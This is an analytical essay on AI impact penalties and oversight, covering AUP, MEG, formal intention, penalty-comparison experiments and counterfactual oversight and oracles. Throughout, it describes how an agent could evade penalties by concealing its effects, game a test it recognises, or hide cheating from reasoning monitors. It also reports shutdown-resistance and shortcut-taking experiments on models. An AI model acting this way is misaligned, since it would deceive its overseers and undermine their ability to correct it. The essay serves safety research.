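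Two small changes to the device defeat this rule. If it makes two paperclips, it leaves a total of 62, and no action with a smaller penalty can match that total. If it also hides its own construction, its penalty falls to 0.005, which is half the penalty of making a paperclip by hand, and it leaves the same total. The rule then allows the device and flags the handmade paperclip.

### Scoring how well the goal explains an action

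Another option is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how well the goal explains the agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) defines such a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people can credit a system with a goal to the extent that doing so helps predict what the system will do.

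MEG compares a prediction that the agent chooses at random with a prediction that it achieves some level of success at the goal and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the second prediction gives each option $d$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(d)}$, where $U(d)$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ is how strongly the agent favours better options. When $\beta$ is zero, every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the best option becomes almost certain. A negative $\beta$ describes an agent that favours worse options.

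The score uses whichever prediction of this form fits the agent's actual policy $\pi$ best, and measures how far it improves on random guessing:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$. $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the agent can observe when it makes decision $D$, $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has there, and $\pi^{\text{maxent}}$ ranges over the "otherwise random" policies.

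For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8 and has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has an average of −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

To apply MEG to the factory, we can treat the first step as a single decision and use the attainable totals as utilities. Each row gives the score of an agent that always chooses that action.

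| First action | Attainable total | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 1.39 |
| Make one paperclip by hand | 61 | 0.17 |
| Build the device that also makes a paperclip | 61 | 0.17 |
| Start seizing the factory | 70 | 1.39 |

The device and the handmade paperclip have the same score because MEG's predictions depend only on utility, so two options with equal utility get equal probabilities whatever the value of $\beta$. Inaction scores as high as the seizure because an agent that reliably picks the worst option is as predictable as one that reliably picks the best. MacDermott and colleagues note this property and suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. That would separate inaction from the seizure, but it would give the honest agent a score of −0.17, because that agent does worse than a random choice among the four actions, which would leave an average total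 of 63.

MEG was designed to help researchers and companies track how goal-directed AI systems are, not to detect evasion. But one of the paper's experiments suggests why a tiny benefit is poor evidence of a good motive. Enlarging the target area that an agent had to reach in a small grid world lowered the score of the optimal policy for that target, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of deliberate optimization.

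A designer could also use the score to compare explanations, such as "the agent maximizes the goal" and "the agent maximizes the goal minus the penalty". But the second explanation would also be the better fit for an honest agent that holds back because of the penalty. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a related difficulty for all such measures by asking how an observer could distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within a certain number of minutes. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, so goal-directedness has no objective measure.

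MEG also covers only the conditions in which someone observes the agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those conditions might separate an agent's true goals from goals that happen to match its behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

### Asking whether the benefit was the reason

The agent would build the concealment device even if the device made no paperclip, as long as no test prevented it. Formal definitions of intention are meant to capture this difference between an outcome that an action produces and an outcome that motivates it.

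Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people intend an outcome if they would not have acted as they did had the action made no difference to it. Their definition imagines fixing a set of outcomes $O$ at the values that action $a$ would give them, and then asks whether some alternative $a'$ would be at least as good:

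$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \text{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(a' \text{ with } O \text{ fixed as under } a)\bigr]$$

$\text{REF}(a)$ is the set of alternatives that the person making the judgment chooses to consider. The agent intends to affect everything in $O$ if this condition holds for $O$ but not for any smaller part of it. Without the second requirement, side effects would count as intended.

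An agent that builds the one-paperclip device and seizes the factory scores 0.57. If it could have the extra paperclip without building the device, its best alternative would be to make ten more by hand, which scores only 0.06, so it would still build the device. But if the factory's penalty were already 0.2, the agent would skip the device and seize the factory immediately, scoring 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. The agent therefore intends the lower penalty, not the extra paperclip.

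The honest agent gives the opposite result. If it could have a paperclip without making it, it wouldn't make that one. Making a paperclip by hand also leaves the factory's penalty at 1.2, so fixing the penalty there changes nothing. The definition distinguishes the two actions even though both leave the same attainable total.

This approach also avoids the problem of half-finished work, because it uses the agent's own plan for what to do next. An honest agent starts a paperclip that takes two steps to make because it plans to finish it, and it doesn't matter what an unconstrained optimizer would do with the half-made one.

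A larger by-product makes the test harder to apply. Suppose an improved device yields 30 paperclips, and the agent can build only one. The agent can now make at most 90 paperclips. If we divide paperclip totals by 100 and keep the earlier penalties, building this device and then seizing the factory scores 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

| What the agent can have without the device | Best score without the device | Does it still build the device? |
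|---|---|---|
| Neither benefit | 0.00 | Yes |
| The 30 paperclips | 0.30 | Yes |
| The lower penalty | 0.50 | Yes |
| Both | 0.80 | No |

Either benefit is enough to justify the device, so removing one reason at a time would suggest that the agent intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem with the example of Louis, who bombs a table where two people are having lunch. He wants both dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one. Their definition handles this by fixing both outcomes together. Under it, Louis intends both deaths, and the agent likewise intends both the paperclips and the lower penalty.

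An unconstrained optimizer would build this device for the paperclips alone, so both of Turner's rules allow it. The definition of intention still shows that the agent wants the lower penalty, but it doesn't settle whether a designer should forbid an action that has both an acceptable and an unacceptable reason.

The choice of alternatives can help with this. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both outcomes. If the alternative is a job that pays the same but pleases his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

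Suppose the agent could have built a plain machine that makes the same 30 paperclips, carries the same penalty of 0.1 and hides nothing. If the factory penalty were lower either way, the plain machine would be just as good as the device, so the agent's only reason to choose the device over it is the lower factory penalty. But someone has to think of the plain machine and include it as an option, just as someone has to list the shopping trip without the extra stop under the greedy rule.

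### Choosing what to hold fixed

An honest agent works by hand because seizing the factory would incur too large a penalty. If its total penalty stayed at 0.10 whatever it did, it would seize the factory and score 0.90 instead of 0.04. By the definition above, its restraint is therefore also intended to keep the penalty low.

To distinguish restraint from evasion, the test has to hold fixed the penalties on particular future plans, not the total penalty. An agent that shows restraint avoids a heavily penalized plan, while an agent that builds the device reduces that plan's penalty. A program could calculate the penalty each later plan would carry after the device is built, apply those penalties without the device, and check whether the agent still builds the device. This wouldn't require any information about how the device works.

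However, a genuine precaution can also lower the penalty for a later plan. If a robot lays down a dust sheet before painting, the penalty for painting falls because the painting does less damage. The robot wouldn't use the sheet if it could have the lower penalty without it, and an unconstrained optimizer wouldn't use one either. Both tests would therefore flag the dust sheet along with the concealment device, unless someone could check separately whether the harm had fallen too.

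### Inferring reasons from changes in behaviour

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires knowledge of the agent's beliefs and utilities. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a version that relies on behaviour. An observer records the agent's policy in the original situation, guarantees some outcome, and records the policy again. If the policy changes, the outcome was intended. This version also requires the observer to consider the smallest set of outcomes that produces the change.

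They prove that this test agrees with their definition based on beliefs and utilities if the agent acts optimally in every altered situation and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. Their definition also fixes a problem in one of the earlier definitions, which could imply that an agent intends something it can't influence. For example, a recommendation system that earns credit for viewing time benefits when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it does not intend this. Similarly, an agent whose penalty fell because a sensor broke by itself would not have intended the fall.

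The behavioural test doesn't require calculating what an unconstrained optimizer would do, but it does require observing the real agent's policy under conditions that may never arise naturally. Besides recording what the agent did in the original factory, someone has to put the agent, or a copy of it, in another factory where the penalty is already low, and the agent has to believe that it is low.

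An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows why the altered situation is useful. Researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right. The agent collected the coin in those levels, but when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept heading for the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour. Getting the coin in training was a by-product, like the paperclip from the press. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its route to collect them.

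Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped trying once the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. The apple case is a useful control because it shows that the model wasn't just reacting to any change in the conversation.

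In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the definition implies that the model intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

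This problem is common with language models. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Telling a model that its penalty is already low could therefore change how it interprets its task.

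Later experiments have used similar changes to investigate why models misbehave. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined a test in which a model works through maths problems and learns that requesting the next one will shut it down. Even after being told to allow the shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro requested the next problem immediately in only 84% of 1,000 runs. It complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers, and every time when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths.

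The first of these changes closely resembles the behavioural test. Once the model could finish its task, it stopped resisting, which suggests it had resisted in order to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. A commenter objected that avoiding shutdown to complete a task is the kind of reasoning that worries people. On this view, clearer instructions outweighed that reasoning but didn't show that it was absent. The two sides disagree less about the model's immediate reason than about how far that reason would generalize.

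*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes this kind of comparison in a larger benchmark. It gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget credits to keep a service from slowing down. Each task had eight versions, which differed in features such as whether the rules allowed the shortcut and whether it was useful. The full benchmark had 1,680 runs.

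In two versions, the rules permitted the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one. Models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped and about 0.5% when it didn't. In another pair, the rules forbade the shortcut, and blocking the official procedure raised use of the shortcut from 4 runs in 210 to 37. These results suggest that models took the shortcut partly because it was useful. But they are averages over many models and tasks, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that they record behaviour, not hidden goals.

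To test for penalty evasion, researchers would have to reverse the first comparison by keeping an action's benefit to the task, removing its effect on the penalty, and checking whether the agent still takes it. They would also need to rule out mistakes. A coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it may be scheming or merely confused, as Singh, Kroiz and colleagues point out in *Why Did My Model Do That?*. A confused agent might change its behaviour after almost any edit, and researchers using this test could mistake that change for evidence of a motive.

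An agent that recognizes the test can also manipulate the result. If the factory's penalty is already low, building the one-paperclip device lowers the agent's score from 0.80 to 0.57, but makes the device look as if it has some other purpose. An agent that cares only about its current epoch has no reason to accept that loss, but one that also cares about later epochs might give up 0.23 in the test so that it can keep using the device, which is worth 0.53 each time. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

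## Estimating what an unconstrained optimizer would do

The attainable totals in the paperclip factory are easy to calculate because the agent has few options and nothing happens by chance. A program that applied Turner's rules to a real agent would have to estimate such totals for a world that nobody can describe completely.

For every action it checks, the program has to search its model of the world twice, once for the optimizer's best continuation after the action and once for its best continuation after inaction. The greedy rule requires a search for every available action. After the agent moves and observes the result, the program has to start again for the next step.

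### How quickly the search grows

The most direct method is to try every possible plan. If an agent chooses among 10 actions at each of 10 steps, there are $10^{10}$, or 10 billion, possible sequences. To judge one action on the first step, the strict-improvement rule requires comparing two sets of nine-step continuations, 2 billion sequences in all, while the greedy rule requires examining all 10 billion.

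A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would finish the greedy calculation in 10 seconds, but it would need more than 3,000 years if the plan had 20 steps. An agent that acted once per second would take about three billion steps in Turner's hundred-year epoch.

Randomness in the environment makes the search even larger. *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines attainable utility with an expectimax search, which takes the maximum over the agent's actions and the average over the observations that could follow each one. With 10 actions and only two possible observations after each, a 10-step search has $20^{10}$ branches, or about 10 trillion.

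Planners can avoid most of this work when many sequences lead to the same situation. In the factory, the number of paperclips an optimizer can still make depends only on how many steps remain and how much of the three-step seizure is complete. That gives 10 × 4 = 40 situations, and a program can work backward from the last step, storing the best continuation for each one. But Turner's 2018 goals score whole histories, so two sequences that leave the world in the same state may still earn different scores. Even when only the present state matters, a hundred on/off switches have about $10^{30}$ combinations.

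Learning provides an estimate with less computation. In Q-learning, a program stores a value for each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the value of the action it took toward the reward it received plus the value of the best next action. Checking an action then takes two lookups instead of two searches. Turner found it encouraging that learned values reproduced some of AUP's good behaviour, but didn't know how to make the full method tractable without losing its attractive properties.

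### When an error reverses the verdict

The strict-improvement rule depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Making a paperclip by hand on the first step leaves a total of 61, while inaction leaves 60. If the program overestimates the total for inaction by 2%, it compares 61 with 61.2 and flags the paperclip.

The concealment device is even more sensitive to error because its true gain is zero, so any error in its favour lets it pass. The next table shows how often each action would pass if each estimated total had its own random error, with a bell-shaped distribution around zero.

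| Standard deviation of the error | Start seizing the factory (true gain 10) | Make a paperclip by hand (true gain 1) | Build the device (true gain 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 paperclips (1% of 60) | Over 99.9% | 88% | 50% |
| 3 paperclips (5% of 60) | 99% | 59% | 50% |

With errors of 5%, the rule can barely distinguish the honest action from the device, but it still reliably allows the seizure. A designer could require a minimum estimated gain to account for error. With errors of 1%, a minimum of about two paperclips would allow the device only 1% of the time, but it would also block 87% of the handmade paperclips.

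An agent could do better than these percentages suggest by trying different designs. If each design has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 63%. Turner listed a version of this problem among the open questions for AUP, asking how to approximate AUP without running into "Goodhart's curse", in which a search for high estimates tends to select the cases where the estimates are wrong.

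Some errors cancel in the difference between the two totals. If the program overestimates the factory's output as 12 paperclips per step instead of 10, it estimates totals of 73 for the handmade paperclip and 72 for inaction, so the difference is still one. Errors are more likely to cancel if the program uses the same model for both totals and simulates the same chance events in each.

A planner that misses a whole strategy causes a different kind of error. Suppose the planner fails to find the strategy of seizing the factory. Like the successor that couldn't seize it, this planner allows honest work by hand and flags the device. It also flags the first step of the seizure. But these results depend on the planner missing that strategy, and a better planner would allow the seizure again. A weak planner can also flag useful work. If the agent starts building a tool that would double its output,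 and the planner can't find a way to use the tool, it flags the work as a waste of time.

### The risk of running the optimizer

Improving the planner makes its estimates more accurate, but it also makes the planner better at finding dangerous plans. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of situations, most goals have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. It also extends the result to many decision procedures that are not optimal.

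These theorems describe a tendency that some goals don't follow. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Spending a turn to remove that limit would increase the person's power, but for almost any destination, going there directly would be quicker. An unconstrained optimizer may therefore have a harmless plan for some tasks, but the designer would have to run the planner to find out.

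A designer could confine the planner to a simulation and let it output only the two totals, which is much safer than letting it act. But if the simulation is accurate, the computer running it will contain a workable plan for taking over the factory. Under the greedy rule, the penalized agent also learns the first action in that plan. If the planner is a trained agent, the designer has to trust estimates from an agent with no penalty when deciding what the penalized agent may do.

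Learning the totals from experience can also be risky. In *Conservative Agency*, some agents explored at random for 4,000 episodes to learn how attainable each goal was. This does no damage in a small simulated world, but a factory robot that learned the same way would have to break equipment to find out how the damage affects what it can achieve.

### The AUP experiments

In a 2018 post, Turner tested the AUP penalty in seven gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares. The agent had to finish a task without causing a particular side effect, such as breaking a vase or disabling its off-switch. One version of the agent planned ahead using the simulator, and another used Q-learning. The Q-learning agent failed the off-switch test because it could compare acting with waiting for only one step. Turner thought the results supported the basic reasoning behind AUP, but also reported the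 objection that such tests were like demonstrating a powerful intelligence by having it play tic-tac-toe.

The 2019 paper made a more systematic comparison, using five gridworlds. In each, the agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It earned 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from a performance score that the agent never saw. The penalty usually covered 30 randomly generated goals, although five were enough to produce conservative behaviour.

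The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each world. The agent with the older baseline compares the present with a world in which it never acted.

| Agent | Doesn't wedge the crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Doesn't disable the off-switch | Doesn't put the rescued vase back | Doesn't block a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, looking nine steps ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
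| AUP, using learned values only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with the older baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The off-switch result shows that an approximation that takes little compute can greatly understate the penalty. Suppose the only goal in the penalty set is to stay switched on, and each step spent on is worth 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the agent disables the switch now, that value is still attainable. If it does nothing for one step, an optimizer that took over could disable the switch on the next step, so 249 is attainable. The one-step penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch prevents the shutdown. Looking far enough ahead to include the shutdown gives a much larger penalty.

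Two of the penalized agents in the vase world evaded the penalty. They rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break, offsetting the rescue as in the earlier conveyor belt example. The agent with no penalty left the vase alone after rescuing it. Either of Turner's rules would have flagged putting the vase back, because doing so earned no further reward. Turner and colleagues instead prevented this behavior by changing the baseline.

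The rules would have worked less well in the crate world. The AUP agent takes a slightly longer route around the crate, while the agent with no penalty pushes it into the corner. The greedy rule would flag the detour as soon as it left the shortest route. The strict-improvement rule's result would depend on the map. If the first step of the detour led away from the shortest route, the rule would flag it, because an optimizer that took over would have to walk back, delaying the reward by two steps, compared with one for inaction. Each step of delay reduces the reward by only 0.4%, so an error of half a percent in the learned values could change the result.

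Later experiments used SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether cells in a grid live or die. Turner told AXRP that a single penalized goal was enough there. A neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, and the penalized goal was to make that number high. The agent could still complete its tasks, and sometimes earned more reward than an agent with no penalty. Turner's thesis describes the extra computation as small.

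This suggests the strict-improvement rule might be practical to compute in environments of that size. A designer would have to train one more set of values, for the agent's own goal without the penalty, and compare two values at each step. But the 2018 experiments did not include intent verification, the 2019 paper does not mention it, and no implementation seems to have appeared since.

Turner also became less hopeful about the larger project, and by 2020 thought there was a decent chance that no simple, airtight formula for AUP existed, mostly because specifying any reward function perfectly is so difficult. In the AXRP interview, Turner leaned toward thinking there was no clean way to stop a very capable utility maximizer from seeking power, though some measure of its ability to pursue its main goal might still work. Turner expected that even with a perfect penalty, companies would compete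 by allowing their systems a little more impact each time.

The thesis presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact but says it is not a reliable way to prevent power-seeking. Turner later called it a misconception that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. If that is right, an optimizer of the reward function may be a poor guide even to what an agent trained without a penalty would do.

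### Scoring actions without computing optimal plans

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the AUP penalty but avoids most of the computation. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score. Overseers, which can be smaller AI models, then score the same actions. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The system chooses the action with the highest utility minus $\lambda$ times the penalty.

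The system adjusts $\lambda$ after each choice according to

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the chosen action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ controls how quickly $\lambda$ changes. With $\eta$ at 0.3 and $\alpha$ at 5%, a harmful choice raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless choices to cancel one harmful choice, which keeps the long-run rate near one in 20.

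In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. It had the most turns for the first patch, fewer for the second and the fewest for the third, which served as the baseline. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security vulnerability in the first patch. Ten overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch alongside four random files from the project.

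| Setting | Chosen patches with a vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stayed close to the target, but at a target of 5%, the system kept only about an eighth of the unpenalized agent's improvement over the baseline. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, one of two text-based games in the study, however, a target of 15% reduced ethical violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

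The paper also compares the method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where the risk of harming wildlife changes with the seasons. At nearly equal rates of harm, the agent earned a total reward of 70 with the adjustable penalty and 62 with a fixed one.

Because the penalty is a quantity, the system can tolerate some scoring error. Suppose the best harmful action has a utility advantage of 0.8 over the baseline and harmful actions have a penalty of at least 2. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.4 then rules them out. If the overseers' combined error can reach 0.5, the paper's bound lowers the guaranteed penalty by twice that amount, to 1, so $\lambda$ has to be 0.8. A larger $\lambda$ can't help the strict-improvement rule in the same way, because that rule has to detect whether a difference is above zero.

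The paper does not address penalty evasion. Its system applies the penalty when choosing among finished proposals, and the agent in the experiment did not learn to lower the penalty. The vulnerabilities were meant to look like plausible design choices, but the researchers did not test whether an agent would shape its patches to influence the overseers' scores.

An agent that learned to do so could badly weaken the method. Suppose a harmful patch has a utility advantage of 0.5, but the overseers score it so much like the baseline that its penalty is only 0.01. The system would have to raise $\lambda$ to 50 to reject it. Starting from zero with the settings above, reaching that value would take at least 176 harmful choices, and by then the system would also reject almost every honest patch. If the penalty were exactly zero, no value of $\lambda$ would be enough to reject the harmful patch.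 The paper's guarantee assumes this never happens.

The adjustment also requires someone to notice the harm. The researchers knew which patches contained a vulnerability because they had requested it. In ordinary use, a vulnerability that nobody found would count as a harmless choice and lower $\lambda$. The researchers acknowledge that reliable information about harm is often scarce, and that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

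Adding Turner's rules to this experiment would not have caught the vulnerabilities. The utility score was the number of turns the agent had spent on a patch, so the first two patches both improved on the baseline and would pass the strict-improvement rule. The greedy rule would allow only the baseline and the first patch, and would flag the second patch, even though only the first ever contained a vulnerability.

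### Training one model with the penalty and one without

Researchers can train two similar models on the same tasks, penalize only one, and use the other as a practical substitute for the unconstrained optimizer. Its behavior shows what training on the goal alone produces, including the ordinary mistakes and habits of a trained model. Researchers don't have to calculate an optimal plan.

Suppose researchers penalize a coding model whenever its written reasoning mentions a plan to cheat on a test. They then give 1,000 tasks to both this model and an unpenalized one, and check the finished code separately for cheating.

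| Result in 1,000 tasks | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating mentioned in the reasoning | 180 | 60 |
| Cheating not mentioned | 20 | 130 |
| All cheating | 200 | 190 |

The separate check shows that cheating fell by 5%, whereas the reasoning alone would suggest a drop of two thirds. Most of the apparent improvement came from the agent no longer mentioning its cheating in its reasoning.

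Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found this kind of concealment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had one language model monitor another's written reasoning on coding tasks, which could catch far more cheating than monitoring actions and outputs alone. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much, the agents hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate.

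Google produced a similar result by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

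These figures measure different things. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The much larger drop in terminology would then mostly mean that the model discussed its shortcuts more briefly or in different words.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase, because a model can also find more shortcuts by training for longer. Several pairs of runs would give a better estimate of how much the results vary by chance.

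Neither study tested Turner's 2018 rules. Both measured how often a behaviour occurred, not whether a particular action would have helped an unconstrained optimizer. In the invented example above, the penalized model cheats silently 130 times and the unpenalized model does so 20 times. The comparison suggests that the penalty accounts for about 110 of the silent cases, but it can't show which ones.

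Looking at rates avoids the main difficulty with honest restraint. A model that really cheats less because of the penalty will differ from the unpenalized model, as it should, and the separate check will show less cheating. The 2019 gridworlds had much the same design. Their hidden score showed that the AUP agent had changed its behaviour usefully in the crate world, and that putting the vase back was no improvement.

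The method depends entirely on that separate measure. Coding tasks often have one, because researchers can inspect the program or test it further. They also have to keep the measure out of training, or the model may learn to evade it as well. For a penalty on large effects in the world, a good independent measure would have to detect effects that the agent had hidden to avoid the penalty. In the example of the city that became a paperclip factory, it would have to detect the factory despite the display.

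## Random human review as a complement or alternative

People can also examine some of the agent's decisions themselves, which provides a separate measure. If a parent checks on a child only at midnight, the child can plan around the check. The child can't do this if the parent records the whole evening and later plays back a few random minutes, because the child never knows whether the parent will hear the current minute.

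Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version of this for AI systems and called it counterfactual oversight. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he describes a system that consults a person very rarely. The rest of the time, it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

### How counterfactual oversight works

The procedure has four steps:

1. The system predicts how a person would rate its options, and uses the prediction to decide.
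2. A random draw determines whether a person will actually rate the decision. Christiano's example uses a probability of 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000.
3. If the draw selects the decision, a person studies the context and gives a rating, possibly long afterwards.
4. The system trains on the rating, which improves its later predictions.

In Christiano's first description, the coin toss comes before the decision, and the system must be unable to predict the result. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* puts the toss after the decision, so the system has no result to discover in advance.

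A reviewer can spend hours on a decision the machine made in a second, because nobody has to wait for the rating. Christiano imagines one person overseeing a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. The system can also generalize from what it has learned about people, just as someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict objections to any plan that involves dropping them.

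To apply random human review to penalty evasion, reviewers would rate whether an action reduced the harm or only the measured penalty. An agent that predicted their ratings well would avoid building the concealment device because a reviewer would object to it. It could still start a paperclip that takes two steps to make, since a reviewer can see what a half-made paperclip is for without anyone calculating what an unconstrained optimizer would do with it.

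### What the random draw guarantees

Let $p$ be the review rate. If the draw is independent of everything the system can observe or influence, then for every situation and decision,

$$P(\text{reviewed} \mid \text{situation, decision}) = p.$$

The rated decisions are therefore a fair sample of all decisions. If the system evades the penalty in 2% of its decisions, it also does so in 2% of the rated ones, on average. It can't behave well only in the rated cases, because nothing distinguishes them when it acts.

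Ordinary training lacks this property. Developers usually collect examples, train a system and then deploy it. The world may have changed by then, or the system may have learned a pattern that holds only in the training examples. Christiano's procedure addresses both problems by continuing to train on a random sample of the system's current work.

The guarantee depends on the draw being unpredictable. A designer could use a cryptographic random number generator, though Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need one. The guarantee also applies only to average performance. A system can do well on every rated case and still fail in a rare situation that the sample missed.

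Choosing decisions for review at random also does not make the human ratings correct. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a summary of Christiano's research grant, lists two problems for the project to study. The system may predict the person's judgment wrongly, and some decisions may be too complex for a person to judge unaided. Christiano also acknowledged that every form of oversight requires the system to "go along with it", since a flexible system trying to cut people out would have many opportunities.

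### The connection with counterfactual oracles

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still affect events. If investors trust an oracle's prediction that a company will fail, they may sell their shares and cause the failure. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to choose self-fulfilling predictions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. Occasionally, a random "erasure event" hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens, compares the outcome with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is

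$$R' = I_E R,$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $R$ is the reward for accuracy. Only hidden answers can earn anything, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

A test of the design used 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the oracle's prediction if people did. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. An oracle trained on public predictions could have reached zero error by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions but not when people did, as the design intends.

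Wei Dai's 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that counterfactual oracles and Christiano's counterfactual oversight are the same idea. An erasure means that the draw has selected the current episode for training. Counterfactual oversight is a counterfactual oracle whose question is what a person would say. In both, the system keeps learning, and its prediction stays hidden until the correct answer has been recorded, so the prediction can't influence that answer.

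This protection is weaker when people review an agent's actions. The agent's prediction of the rating can stay sealed, but the reviewer has to look at the action, so an agent that wants a high rating can choose an action that looks harmless.

### Objections to the oracle design

Turner objected in the comments that the oracle's output could affect the grader, since the grader is a physical device. Making the grader very hard to hack doesn't solve the underlying problem, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Dai thought the risk seemed much smaller if a simple program compared a stored answer with a label that someone had produced independently.

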